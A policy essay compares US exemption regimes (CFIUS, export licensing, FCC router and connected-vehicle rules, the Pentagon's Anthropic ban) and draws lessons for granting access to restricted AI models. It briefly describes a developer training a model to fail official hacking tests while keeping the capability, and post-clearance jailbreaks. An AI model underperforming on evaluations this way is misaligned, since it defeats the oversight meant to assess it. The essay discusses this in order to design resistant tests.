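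CFIUS imposed only two such penalties between 1975 and 2022, then seven in 2023 and 2024. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* puts the total for the four from 2024 at nearly $88 million. One of the four was a $1.25 million penalty, the most the rules then allowed, for a filing with five material misstatements, including forged signatures. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Penalties and Stronger Enforcement Authorities on Foreign Investment in U.S* reports that the Treasury has since raised the general maximum from $250,000 to $5 million, with a separate calculation for breaches of mitigation agreements. CFIUS can also reopen the deal, which may deter a large company more than a fine.

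The annual report for 2025 lists two formal findings that parties had failed to make a mandatory filing, and no penalties. Low numbers in a single year could reflect better compliance, fewer inspections, or cases that take more than a year to finish.

### Withdrawing and refiling

Parties that are running out of time can ask to withdraw their notice and refile it, which starts a new 45-day review. Parties withdrew 61 of the 207 notices in 2025 and refiled 51 of them, so the notices represent considerably fewer than 207 deals. They abandoned the other ten deals, seven over security concerns and three for commercial reasons.

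In most of these cases, CFIUS had told the parties that their deal posed a risk, and they wanted more time to consider CFIUS's terms. Refiling lets them keep negotiating and avoid a public prohibition. It also gives CFIUS up to 90 more days without having to justify an extension. Refilings outnumbered extensions by more than six to one. CFIUS also gains leverage, because the parties need its approval to withdraw and their case may go to the President if it refuses.

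The burden falls mostly on people outside the negotiation. A seller may have to wait six months or more for its money, and a startup that needs foreign investment to meet its payroll may not last that long. Chinese investors seem to go through the most rounds of review. They filed more notices than investors from any other country in 2025, but investors from Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Canada had the most deals when CFIUS counted each deal once.

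Congress knew about this problem when it created mandatory declarations. The statute forbids CFIUS from requesting or recommending that parties withdraw and refile such a declaration, except to correct material errors. It has no equivalent rule for full notices, where the delays are longer.

Law firms disagree about whether the latest figures are cause for concern. Kirkland & Ellis' *CFIUS at 50* (2026) cites more withdrawals and abandoned deals and concludes that adverse outcomes have not stabilized. Clifford Chance's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026) attributes the rise in refilings and extensions at least partly to the long government shutdown in late 2025. The longer record favors Clifford Chance. Parties withdrew 28% of notices during investigation in 2025, up from 23% in 2024, but the share was about 30% in both 2017 and 2022, which had no shutdown of that length.

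Presidents have blocked only 11 deals since 1990, and the orders against two of them were never enforced. Over the past ten years, parties withdrew 536 notices during investigation, while only nine led to a presidential decision. Negotiation settles most of the difficult cases, and the President's power to block a deal matters mainly because both sides want to avoid its use.

### The fast track for known investors

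In May 2025 the Treasury announced a quicker route for investors from allied and partner countries who file often. According to The National's *US expects to roll out fast-track foreign investment programme next year* (2026), the route was still a pilot in September 2026, and Chris Pilkerton, the Treasury official in charge, said that month that he expected it to go live early in 2027.

Under the Known Investor Program, CFIUS collects detailed information about an investor before there is a deal to review. This makes sense under the three-part test, because much of the threat depends on who the investor is and changes little from one purchase to the next. Vulnerability and consequence depend on the target, so officials would still have to assess them for each deal.

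The Treasury published its proposed criteria for the Known Investor Program in February 2026 and asked for comments. According to Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *CFIUS Seeks Public Input on Proposed Known Investor Program*, they include a history of filings with CFIUS, a clean compliance record, and limited ties to adversary countries. Cleary Gottlieb's *Treasury Seeks Public Input on CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026) notes that the criteria aren't formally limited to particular countries.

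Publishing the criteria before the program begins is better practice than sending a letter with a list of approved names. But requiring past filings favors established investors. A new fund from Canada could be as safe as an old one and still not qualify.

CFIUS already had a small exemption power of this kind. It can waive the mandatory declaration for an investor that has a history of cooperation and shows that no foreign government directs its investments. It granted no waivers in 2025.

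### Nippon Steel and the limits of the process

Nine agencies, fixed stages and a requirement of credible evidence should make it hard to decide a case on political grounds. Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel tested these safeguards in an election year. In March 2024, before CFIUS had finished its work, President Biden said U.S. Steel should remain American-owned. Donald Trump, then running against him, had already promised to block the sale. In September, CFIUS let the companies withdraw and refile, which moved the decision past the November election.

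The members couldn't agree, so the case went to Biden, who prohibited the purchase in January 2025. Trump then ordered a new review, and in June he allowed the deal subject to a national security agreement. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreement gives the US government some rights in U.S. Steel.

Biden and Trump thus reached opposite decisions on the same buyer and target, under the same statute, within six months. The second deal may have been safer because it came with binding commitments, as Trump's supporters can argue, but Biden could also have approved the purchase with conditions. Both men had taken a public position before any official finding. Japan is also a close ally, while nearly all the other buyers on the list of prohibited deals were Chinese or had Chinese backers.

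The procedure partly worked, because the agencies had to tell the President when they disagreed, and Biden had to issue a decision under his own name by a fixed date. But nothing in the statute made him follow the evidence, since courts can't review his findings. The safe harbor didn't prevent the reversal either, because it protects only deals that the government has allowed, so a new President can reopen a prohibition at any time.

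One famous case is weak evidence of how CFIUS handles the hundreds of filings that politicians never mention. Assistant secretaries and their staff decide those, and they have less to gain than politicians do from pleasing voters in Pennsylvania. CFIUS's procedures most likely restrain the officials inside the committee much better than they restrain the President, and the difference probably matters most when a deal is famous.

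### What would carry over to AI

Shared decision-making would be the easiest feature of CFIUS to copy. Commerce restricted Anthropic's models without interagency review. Under a CFIUS-style rule, the department would have had to persuade other departments, and the intelligence agencies would have assessed the threat without voting on the remedy. This would take longer, but officials could handle emergencies with temporary conditions like those CFIUS uses. They could restrict a model immediately but would have to justify the restriction within a fixed period.

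Fixed stages would help small developers most, since they lack Anthropic's access to officials. But the time limits would need to be shorter than those of CFIUS. A full CFIUS review and investigation takes 90 days, and Anthropic released Fable 5.1 only 84 days after Fable 5, so officials might still have been considering the first model when the second came out. The process would also need a rule against restarting the review period by mutual consent, or the deadlines would have little effect in the hardest cases.

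CFIUS also handles relatively few filings (347 in 2025), most of them from large companies that could afford specialist lawyers. Frontier developers fit that description, but many of the organizations that want access to their models don't. A regional hospital that needs a restricted model to check its own network can't spend three months negotiating with nine agencies. It would need a process closer to the five-page declaration, but one that ends in a decision rather than "unable to conclude".

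The finality of a CFIUS safe harbor is harder to apply to AI exemptions. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls on Anthropic's models, so the company has much less security than a safe harbor would give it. But a safe harbor works for CFIUS because a deal mostly stays the same after clearance. The parties describe who is buying what, and they can file again if the terms change materially. An AI developer can retrain a model or give it new tools after clearance, and an outsider can discover a jailbreak that nobody knew about when officials tested the model. The developer would not have lied or broken any promise, so officials would have no ground to reopen the case under CFIUS's rules.

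An AI safe harbor could cover a specific version of a model and be reopened if there is new evidence of a serious danger. CFIUS's mitigation agreements are a better precedent for this than its clearances, because they already deal with businesses that change. These agreements can require a company to get the government's approval before it moves its data, and a similar term could require approval before a company weakens a model's safeguards.

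## The test an applicant must meet and the conditions attached to a grant

The rules for exempting someone from a security restriction have no common test. Some require the applicant to show that a product is safe enough, while others only require an official to find that the government needs it. CFIUS, by contrast, applies one risk test to every deal it reviews.

### Tests of need

The *No Adversarial AI Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025), a bill introduced in June 2025, would have federal agencies consider removing AI made in countries such as China and Russia. An agency head could make an exception after finding that the AI was "necessary" for research, for "evaluation, training, testing, or analysis", for counterterrorism or counterintelligence, or to protect mission-critical functions. The agency head would have to notify Congress and the White House budget office in writing, but would not have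 to assess the danger, set conditions or choose an end date. "Analysis" is also a very loose category, since it could describe most office work done with a chatbot.

PolicySoup's *No Adversarial AI Act* lists the Senate bill as still in committee, and Digital Policy Alert's *Public procurement regulation in No Adversarial AI Act (HR 4142)* lists the House version as under deliberation. Congress has already enacted a ban that applies only to the Defense Department. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes section 1532 of that act, which bars the department from using AI from DeepSeek and other covered sources. According to GovWin's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?*, the department can waive the ban only for research, national security analysis or mission-critical functions.

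The Defense Department wrote a stricter test into its ban on Anthropic's products. It designated the company a supply-chain risk in March 2026, after they failed to agree on limits to military use of Anthropic's Claude model, and ordered its units to remove the products within 180 days. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that a unit seeking an exemption must show that its work is mission-critical, directly supports national security operations and has no viable alternative, and must submit a plan for reducing the risk. Only Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, who signed the removal order, can approve the request. The Star's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) adds that she reserved exemptions for "rare and extraordinary circumstances".

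Davies issued a second memo on April 2 that moved the deadline to September 29, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). The new memo was almost identical to the first, so the exemption presumably survived, but it omitted the description of Anthropic as "an unacceptable supply chain risk". Anthropic's lawsuits against the ban were still pending in July.

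Article 46 of the EU's AI Act also bases exemptions on need. According to RGPD's *Derogation from conformity assessment procedure*, a high-risk system can enter the market early for reasons of public security or to protect life and health, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructural assets. A regulator can act only "upon a duly justified request", and the authorization lasts for a limited period while the maker completes the normal assessment.

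artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 46* gives August 2, 2026 as the original start date. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, partly because technical standards and national assessment systems were late. Such delays could stretch Article 46, because a country that lacks assessors can't finish the assessment that is supposed to replace the temporary authorization.

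### Tests of risk

BIS bars carmakers from selling cars in the United States if they contain certain software or connectivity hardware from companies under Chinese or Russian control. The software ban begins with model year 2027 and the hardware ban with model year 2030, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Import Ban on Connected Vehicles Narrowed with General Authorizations*. A carmaker or importer can apply for an exemption, which BIS calls a "specific authorization". The rule, reproduced in eCFR's *ICTS Supply Chain* (2025), requires applicants to identify the ultimate owners of the companies involved, describe their security standards, and assess how well they can keep the Chinese or Russian government away from the technology. BIS then considers whether someone could steal data from the car or control it remotely.

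The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) keeps a Covered List of equipment that it won't authorize for sale because of security risks. In March, the FCC (2026) added all consumer routers produced abroad, except those with a "Conditional Approval" from the Defense Department or the Department of Homeland Security. A producer must disclose every owner with 5% or more of its equity, every component's country of origin, and any supplier it couldn't replace. It must also submit a plan to make the router in the United States. The FCC has since used the same arrangement for power inverters and advanced robots (FCC, August 2026).

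The strictest wording is in an Energy Department rule on workers in sensitive nuclear jobs, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Exemptions* (2018), last amended in 2023. An under secretary may exempt someone from the certification requirements only after finding that this "will not endanger life or property or the common defense and security". The exemption must also be consistent with the national interest. Taken literally, the rule forbids even a very useful exemption if it creates a small danger.

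| Exemption | Who may ask | What must be shown | Who decides | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 46 | Anyone with a "duly justified request" | Exceptional reasons, such as public security | National regulator | Limited, during assessment |
| Connected vehicles | Carmaker or importer | Risk that can reasonably be reduced | BIS | Usually at least one model year |
| Foreign-made routers | Producer | No unacceptable risk; plan for US production | Defense or Homeland Security | Up to 18 months |
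| No Adversarial AI Act (proposed) | No application process | Necessity for one of four purposes | Agency head | No limit |
| Energy Department, 10 CFR 712.4 | Local manager | No danger; consistent with national interest | Under secretary | None stated |
| Defense Department's Anthropic ban | Military unit | Critical work, no alternative, plan to reduce risk | Chief information officer | None reported |

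Under the last three exemptions, the person or company with the most to lose can't apply. Anthropic can't ask to keep its products on a military system, and a nuclear worker needs a manager to make the request. This makes some sense for a test of need, because a military unit knows better than Anthropic whether the unit has an alternative, but it makes less sense for a test of risk, because the developer usually has the best evidence about its safeguards.

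### Presumptions and the burden of proof

A presumption determines who loses when the evidence is missing or evenly balanced. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse unless the applicant gives them a good enough reason to approve. Under a presumption of approval, officials must find a specific reason to refuse. Case-by-case review has no official presumption, but the restriction stays in force until officials act, so an applicant who can't persuade them still loses.

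The router rule is close to a presumption of denial, although the government describes it as an individual assessment. The agencies behind it found that foreign-produced routers pose an unacceptable risk "regardless of the nationality of the producer", so they didn't need evidence against Netgear, an American company, or Finland's Nokia before requiring each to seek approval. Both were approved within two months, which suggests that officials can grant approval quickly despite the general finding when they want to.

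In June 2026 BIS created an Approved Supplier Registry, described in its *General Authorizations*, to which suppliers of some car parts can apply directly. *BIS Updates Connected Vehicle Rule Authorizations*, by ArentFox Schiff, explains that manufacturers will be able to use cleared suppliers and products without requesting their own authorizations. This moves the burden from manufacturers to suppliers, who have to prove their case only once. An AI regulator could let a secure hosting service used by hundreds of hospitals apply in the same way.

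The rules can also separate the burden of producing evidence from the burden of persuading the decision-maker. A developer should have to supply its test results and customer records, because officials may have no other way to get them. But it can't disprove an intelligence report it has never seen, so if officials believe that a particular customer has links to foreign hackers, they should have to produce the evidence, even if the applicant bears the overall burden of persuasion.

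### What a screen's mistakes imply for the standard of proof

Suppose 100 organizations apply to use a restricted model, and five of them are dangerous. Officials use a screen that correctly identifies 90% of dangerous applicants and 90% of safe ones. On average, it refuses 4.5 of the five dangerous applicants and 9.5 of the 95 safe ones. About two-thirds of its 14 refusals are therefore mistaken, because safe applicants far outnumber dangerous ones.

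The result depends heavily on the starting assumptions:

| Dangerous applicants per 100 | Screen's accuracy | Refusals | Share of refusals that are mistaken | Dangerous applicants approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 14 | 68% | 0.5 |
| 1 | 90% | 10.8 | 92% | 0.1 |
| 20 | 90% | 26 | 31% | 2 |
| 5 | 99% | 5.9 | 16% | 0.05 |

A presumption of denial is easier to defend for a group in which many applicants are dangerous than for a group such as American hospitals. However, officials rarely know what share of applicants are dangerous, and that share can change. If approval becomes easy to get, dangerous applicants may apply in greater numbers.

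In the original example, an applicant that fails the screen has a 32% chance of being dangerous. If the government had to show that danger was more likely than not, it couldn't refuse anyone on the basis of the screen alone. Reversing the burden wouldn't change this, because an applicant that fails the screen still has a 68% chance of being safe, which is enough to show that it is more likely safe than not. Officials need a standard of proof that takes into account how bad it would be to approve a dangerous applicant and how bad it would be to refuse a safe one.

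Let *p* be the chance that an applicant is dangerous, *H* the expected harm from approving a dangerous applicant, and *B* the benefit lost by refusing a safe one. Refusal is better when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*B*, or *p* > *B*/(*B* + *H*). If *H* is 20 times *B*, the cutoff is about 5%. Officials should then refuse applicants that fail the screen and approve those that pass, because an applicant that passes has only a 0.6% chance of being dangerous.

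If *H* is 1,000 times *B*, the cutoff falls to 0.1%, and officials should refuse even applicants that pass the screen unless they can improve the screen or limit the damage. Conditions that reduced the harm by 90% would raise the cutoff to about 1%, and applicants that passed could then have access. No official will know these quantities precisely, but the calculation shows why an exemption for a dangerous model should require more confidence than one for a chatbot, and why the standard should depend on the conditions.

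Retesting applicants who fail also reduces wrongful refusals. If the 14 who fail take another test of the same accuracy, officials end up refusing five, of whom about one is safe. But the number of dangerous applicants approved rises from 0.5 to 0.95, so retesting is worthwhile only if wrongful refusals do enough harm. The second test must also make different mistakes from the first, because a reviewer who reads the same file and trusts the same faulty report will mostly repeat the original error.

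### Fixed rules and open standards

A fixed rule lets applicants predict the result and makes unequal treatment easier to spot. It can also produce odd boundaries. BIS's rule covers connected vehicles rated at up to 10,000 pounds, so a heavier truck can carry the same Chinese modem as a prohibited car. Companies and investors can also work around a fixed rule. Under the No Adversarial AI Act, a company counts as a foreign adversary entity if investors from an adversary country own at least 20% of it, so an investor could stay below the threshold by buying 19%. The Act therefore also covers anyone under such investors' "direction or control". That open standard closes the gap, but it makes it harder for companies near the line to tell whether they are covered.

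Officials can apply an open standard such as "unacceptable risk" to technology that didn't exist when the standard was written. They can also stretch its meaning, though courts can limit this. Prabu and Wisniak note that in cases about the mass retention of communications data, the EU's Court of Justice required a national security threat that is "genuine and present or foreseeable" and based on concrete circumstances. It is unclear whether that requirement extends to AI. Court rulings can make an open standard more predictable, but only if people can bring cases and read the decisions.

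Fixed rules probably work best for ordinary cases, with an open standard for the rest. BIS publishes general authorizations that any eligible company can use if it meets the stated conditions, and won't consider an individual application when one of these applies. In June, the FCC exempted toy drones as a category, so their makers no longer have to seek individual approvals. An AI regulator could publish a similar exemption for hospitals that use a restricted model only to check their own networks, and spend its time on unusual requests.

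### A public threshold with a secret test

Officials can publish the result that leads to a restriction while keeping the test itself secret, just as a driving examiner can tell candidates which mistakes will fail them without revealing the route.

For example, the government could announce that it will restrict any model that takes control of at least three out of ten simulated company networks without human help. It would keep the networks' design and flaws classified, because a developer that had the official networks could train its model to fail on them while leaving the underlying ability intact. Developers could still estimate their models' scores before the official test by building their own networks of similar difficulty.

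The developer would still need to know its score and roughly what the model did, so that it could notice if officials had tested the wrong version or counted a harmless action as an attack. An outside expert with a security clearance could also rerun the test. The expert should check that the networks stay about equally difficult from one model to the next, because the public threshold means little if officials can make them easier without telling anyone.

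### Limits on users, uses and time

BIS's authorizations for vehicles cover only the named parties and the transactions described, and BIS can require outside audits and a list of each product's software components. Holders must keep records for ten years. The router approvals vary more in scope. In April, the Defense Department approved entire Netgear product lines. The first approval for Calix, in May, covered one part number, and broader ones followed in June and July. *FCC Drone Ban Update Roundup* notes that the FCC didn't publish the details of the applications behind its first drone approvals. Without such details, outsiders can't tell whether approvals differ in scope because the risks differ.

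An exemption for a hospital that uses a restricted model to find flaws in its network could name the security team and forbid it to share access or scan anyone else's systems. The developer could keep its filters on for tasks the team doesn't need, such as writing malware that spreads by itself. Logs of requests and answers would let an auditor check compliance. They would also list the hospital's unfixed flaws, which would be useful to a criminal, so the conditions should limit who can read the logs and set a deadline, well under ten years, for the hospital to delete them.

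Conditions should also address the risk that justified the restriction. Router producers must describe their planned US investments over the next one to five years and report progress every quarter. The government justifies this on the grounds that dependence on foreign factories is itself a security risk. But US assembly doesn't make a router with badly written software any harder to hack, and a large company can promise more investment than a small one. The Energy Department's rule usefully prevents officials from using its exemption procedure to impose stricter recertification standards than the regulation requires. An AI rule could likewise forbid officials to make an exemption conditional on anything unrelated to the model's risk.

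An end date makes the holder justify the exemption again, so officials don't have to prove that something has gone wrong in order to end it. It can also create a rush of renewals. According to the FCC's August list, approvals for at least ten router makers expire between October 1 and December 18, 2027, so the Defense Department may have to consider most of the renewals at once. The department had set its first drone approvals to end on December 31, 2026, but in July it made them last as long as the producer follows its plan for US production and the products pass updated vetting, according to the FCC's announcement. This change spares companies a renewal but makes officials responsible for noticing problems.

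### Fresh review when a model changes

A carmaker must file a declaration with BIS that its software doesn't come from a prohibited source. It must correct the declaration if it discovers a misleading error about the source. A software update alone doesn't count as a material change, which makes sense because the rule is mainly about who controls the supplier. BIS excludes software components made before March 17, 2026, unless a company under a foreign adversary's control maintains or alters them after that date.

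Frontier models should get a fresh review after any retraining that may improve their hacking ability, any weakening of their safeguards, any new tool that lets them act on outside networks, and any expansion of access to a new kind of user. Trivial changes, such as fixing a typo in the chat window, should not require one.

Reviewing every substantial update from scratch would soon overwhelm officials and might discourage developers from fixing safety problems. Developers could instead repeat the agreed tests after each update and send in the results. If the scores stayed within a set margin, the exemption would carry over to the new version. Otherwise, customers would keep using the old version while officials reviewed the new one. A developer could game this by splitting a large improvement into many small updates, so each comparison should be with the version officials last reviewed in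 full.

A carmaker that learns its products no longer qualify under its declaration has 30 days to stop the prohibited conduct and apply for an authorization. Thirty days would be too long for a serious jailbreak. The AI developer should probably have to restrict the affected function at once and tell officials within a day or two.

### Suspension and revocation

BIS may amend or rescind a vehicle authorization "at any time", and the rule doesn't require a particular reason. A materially false or misleading statement in the application makes the authorization void from the day BIS issued it, so a carmaker's past sales could turn out to have been unlawful. Under the router rule, a producer that knowingly violates the terms or materially misrepresents facts loses its approval and can't apply again.

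Suspension and revocation should require different findings. Officials could suspend an exemption for a short period if they had credible evidence of serious danger, even if the developer had done nothing wrong. They could revoke it for a material lie or breach, as with a CFIUS safe harbor, or for a new risk that no reasonable condition would control. If the applicant had to show need to qualify, they could also end the exemption once a safe alternative became available. A late report would normally call for a warning or fine, because revoking a hospital's exemption over a clerical mistake would harm its patients.

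Users should also get time to switch when the danger allows it. The Defense Department gave its units and contractors about six months to remove Anthropic's products, and later extended the deadline. Breaking Defense notes that even taking an inventory was difficult, because companies may not know which of their suppliers' programs rely on Claude. A hospital could face the same problem if officials revoked an exemption for a model inside its security software. It might need access for a few more weeks, under tighter limits, to keep its defenses running.

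## Deadlines and what happens when they pass

An applicant that meets every condition can still go without an exemption if nobody decides its case. A deadline prevents this only if the rules specify when the period starts, what pauses it ("tolling"), who may extend it, and what happens by default if it ends without a decision. De Mooy points out that the GPT-5.6 episode left undefined when Executive Order 14409's 30-day access period starts, what justifies extending it, and what happens when it expires.

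### Starting and pausing the clock

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has 90 days to resolve an export-license application or refer it to the President. According to the bureau's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, the period begins when BIS registers the application by entering it into its electronic system. BIS must do this "promptly", but it can return a defective application without registering it. If BIS registers an application and then returns it because it couldn't get a flaw corrected, a new 90-day period begins when the company resubmits. A company could therefore wait more than 90 days in total without BIS missing its deadline.

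Several events pause the 90 days, including a delay the applicant agrees to, consultation with another government, and a check on the foreign buyer. The check pauses the 90 days only if officials request it within five days of deciding they need it and report the analysis within five days. The FCC can suspend its informal 180-day timeline for reviewing applications on broader grounds, namely "justifiable delay, the parties' actions, or external events".

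Pauses for questions to the applicant are the hardest to police. If the clock kept running while a developer looked for its customer records, the developer could use up the time by answering slowly. But if questions pause the clock, an official who has fallen behind can ask another one to gain time. Under the export rules, other agencies have 10 days to tell BIS what is missing from a file, though the executive order behind the rules lets them ask for more information once the answers arrive. An AI rule could allow one round of questions by a fixed day and let later questions pause the clock only if they concern new facts.

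### Four default rules

| Default rule | Result at expiry | How an applicant can game it | How an agency can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deemed approval | The applicant may go ahead | Submit an enormous file and wait | Call the file incomplete, or refuse on the last day |
| Deemed refusal | The applicant loses but can appeal | File a weak case to reach a friendlier appeal body | Do nothing and give no reasons |
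| Automatic escalation | A more senior official must decide | Stall the staff and lobby their boss | Pass every awkward case upward |
| Temporary permission | The applicant may go ahead for a limited time | Prolong the review while signing up customers who would suffer if it failed | Keep renewing short permits so that the applicant stays dependent |

BIS's licensing procedure has opposite defaults for when the Defense Department doesn't respond and when BIS itself doesn't. If the Defense Department doesn't send BIS a recommendation with reasons within 30 days, BIS may assume it has no objection. But once BIS tells a company that it intends to refuse a license, the company has 20 days to respond, and the refusal becomes final 45 days after the notice unless BIS tells the company otherwise. The company may never learn whether anyone read its response, but it knows when the refusal became final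 and has 45 days to appeal.

### The export-license ladder

In Executive Order 12981, *Administration of Export Controls* (1995), President Clinton set out the steps for resolving disagreements between agencies. BIS's regulation, 15 CFR 750.4, still follows them.

| Step | Days | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| BIS approves the application, announces that it intends to refuse, or refers it to other agencies | 9 | 9 |
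| Defense, Energy and State recommend approval or refusal | 30 | 39 |
| If they disagree, the chair of the Operating Committee decides | 14 | 53 |
| A dissenting agency may appeal | 5 | 58 |
| The Advisory Committee on Export Policy votes | 11 | 69 |
| A dissenting agency may appeal | 5 | 74 |
| The Export Administration Review Board votes | 11 | 85 |
| A dissenting agency may appeal to the President | 5 | 90 |

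Disagreeing takes more effort at each level. The Operating Committee's chair, whom the Commerce Secretary appoints, considers the agencies' views and anything the applicant presents in person at an open session. An agency appealing to the Advisory Committee, where officials vote on behalf of assistant secretaries, needs a written request from a Senate-confirmed official that cites the legal basis. Only the head of an agency can take the case to the Review Board, which consists of department heads, or to the President, who has no deadline. This effort gives agencies little reason to fight over trivial cases.

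The applicant can't use these steps itself, and the 1995 order gives it no enforceable right to have officials follow them. The steps also give the applicant no remedy if the agencies agree but BIS doesn't issue the license. The regulation requires BIS to resolve or refer every case by day 90, but no mechanism advances the case if BIS misses that deadline.

Some export license applications seem to be stalled. In CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a Washington think tank's survey that doesn't name its respondents, several exporters reported that applications for China appear to sit at the final approval stage while leaders of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) settle their policy. Disputed cases may be delayed too. In a July letter posted by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren asked whether the Operating Committee and the Advisory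 Committee, which handle those cases, still meet regularly. BIS's *Operating Committee (OC)* describes the 14 days for the chair's decision as an average, although the regulation makes them a limit.

### How long BIS takes

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) processed about 30,500 applications in 2025, taking 62 days on average, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. In fiscal 2023, it processed nearly 38,000, taking 38 days on average. BIS defends the 2025 average as well within the 90-day limit, despite a 43-day government shutdown, and close to the 2024 average of 60 days. If its figures are right, most of the increase since fiscal 2023 came before the current administration took office.

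Exporters describe much longer waits. CSIS surveyed 31 of them, mostly large semiconductor firms, in early 2026. Reviews took more than 180 days on average for 56% of them, and only 22% reported averages within the legal limit. *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (Zheng, 2026) reports on a July survey of 31 companies for the US-China Business Council, a trade group. About two-thirds had licenses pending for at least three months, and 31% had some pending for one to two years.

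Both surveys are small, and companies with complaints were probably more likely to respond. But the official average is also flawed, because it covers only applications that BIS has finished processing. If a bureau decides 90 applications in 40 days each and shelves another 10 for a year, it can report an average of 40 days until it finally decides those 10. The US House of Representatives' *BIS Licensing Efficiency Act of 2026* (2026), a bipartisan bill from April, would require BIS to report each quarter its median times and the number of applications pending for 90 days or more. The bill is weaker on the deadline itself, since it says only that BIS "should" decide within 90 days, and an applicant still waiting after 120 days would get an explanation but no decision.

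Caution about China explains some of the delay. In the CSIS survey, the median was 210 days for firms that listed China as a primary market and 135 days for the other firms, of which there were only seven. BIS also says it has stopped "rubber-stamping" applications. In the last three quarters of 2025, it granted 16 new licenses involving companies on its Entity List of foreign security risks, compared with more than 2,100 under the Biden administration. But licenses to send chips to allies such as Canada and Japan took 76 days on average in the first half of 2025, according to industry data in Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*.

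BIS is also short of staff. It processed 53% more applications in 2023 than in 2013, according to *Export Controls* (2025) by GAO, Congress's audit office. The part of BIS that handles licensing had 217 positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024. BIS paused and resumed processing several times in 2025, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US export licensing has almost become stagnant, former official says* (2025).

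The delays are expensive, and they favor companies with connections. More than a third of the companies in Zheng's survey had lost at least tens of millions of dollars. Several firms told CSIS they had hired lawyers with personal ties to BIS officials just to find out where their applications stood.

### Why a deadline can't clear a backlog

When applications arrive about as fast as officials decide them, the number pending equals arrivals per day times the average number of days each application takes. BIS decided about 84 a day in 2025, at an average of 62 days each, so it would have had roughly 5,200 pending. The same calculation for 2023 gives about 4,000. The backlog would therefore have grown by almost a third while the number of decisions fell by a fifth. The real backlog for 2025 is probably larger, because the 62-day average leaves out applications that are still undecided.

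Suppose the office that receives 10 applications a day loses staff and can decide only eight. Its backlog grows by two a day, from 400 to 600 after 100 days, when a new applicant faces a wait of 75 days. A strict 40-day deadline wouldn't enable the remaining staff to decide more applications. About one application in five would eventually pass the deadline undecided, and would then be granted under deemed approval or rejected under deemed refusal. A legislature that sets a deadline therefore also has to pay for enough reviewers to meet it, or exempt the simplest cases from review.

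### Telecom reviews and the objection to fixed deadlines

The FCC asks security agencies to review applications for telecommunications licenses that involve foreign ownership. In 2016 it proposed to give them 90 days, with one 90-day extension, and to assume they had no concerns if they missed the deadline. The agencies objected in *Reply Comments of the National Telecommunications and Information Administration*, which NTIA, part of the Commerce Department, filed for the executive branch. They argued that the FCC might grant a license before they had finished their review, and that some risks would be hard to control afterward.

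One investor group had warned that if silence counts as consent, officials who run out of time will recommend refusal in cases they could have resolved with a few more weeks. The agencies agreed that the proposal would put them in that position. GAO found a similar problem in export licensing, where agencies other than BIS have sometimes recommended refusal just to trigger the dispute process, because BIS shares more information there.

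The agencies also rejected the comparison with CFIUS, which works to fixed deadlines. CFIUS can subpoena information, impose conditions when negotiations stall, and reject a filing if the parties don't answer its questions within three business days. This is a good reason to give AI reviewers similar powers, but it doesn't justify leaving them without a deadline.

Industry groups wanted extensions to be rare and to require a justification. The agencies agreed to explain each extension to the applicant, apart from any classified reasons, but opposed a limit on the number of extensions. Without a limit, the deadline would only oblige them to write a letter every few months. Allowing a single extension, and only if a named senior official signs it, would give reviewers an alternative to a careless approval or a reflexive refusal. Reviewers should also have to cite specific facts and a legal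 basis for any refusal. Boilerplate could satisfy that requirement, so someone outside the agency would need to read a sample of the refusals.

In April 2020, President Trump set deadlines for reviewing foreign participation in US telecom through Executive Order 13913, the *Executive Order on Establishing the Committee for the Assessment of Foreign Participation*. The Attorney General chairs the committee, and the secretaries of Defense and Homeland Security are its other permanent members. The committee has 120 days for a first review and another 90 if standard conditions wouldn't control the risk.

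If the committee wants the FCC to refuse a license or impose unusual conditions, officials from State, Treasury, Commerce and elsewhere have 21 days to object. If they object to a recommendation on a new application, the chair tries to settle the disagreement within 30 days of first notifying them. If that fails, the committee votes and the chair tells the President within seven days. At least 15 more days must pass before the FCC learns the result.

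The order has no default rule, so an application stays pending if the committee misses a deadline. The 120 days don't begin until the chair decides that the applicant has completely answered the committee's questions. The law firm HWG (2020) warned that the deadlines could prove meaningless, since the committee could keep asking questions for months or years before the period starts. The FCC's *Time frames for executive branch review of applications, petitions, and/or other filings* (2021) requires the agencies to tell the FCC when they send questions and when the chair accepts the answers, so the FCC can at least see how long that stage takes.

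### Choosing a default by comparing costs

De Mooy wants frontier models to be released by default when the review deadline passes. To keep a model restricted after that, the government would have to invoke a specific legal authority and state its reasons, much as, in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to go to court. Whether release is a wise default depends on what is under review.

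Suppose the deadline has passed and officials need another 30 days. The expected harm of release is the chance that the applicant or model is dangerous multiplied by the harm it would then do. Waiting adds 30 days of delay. The figures below are invented, but they show how the better choice changes.

| Request | Chance of danger | Harm if dangerous | Expected harm of release | Cost of 30 days' delay | Better default |
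|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital checking its own network | 1% | $10 million | $100,000 | $300,000 | Release |
| Hospital with an unexplained foreign contractor | 5% | $10 million | $500,000 | $300,000 | Keep restricted |
| Publishing a model's weights | 1% | $1 billion | $10 million | $3 million | Keep restricted |
| Offering the same model by remote access | 1% | $100 million | $1 million | $3 million | Release |

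The two hospitals show why officials shouldn't use the average risk of all applicants to judge the applications still undecided at the deadline. Officials usually clear the easy cases first, so the remaining applications are likely to be more dangerous than most.

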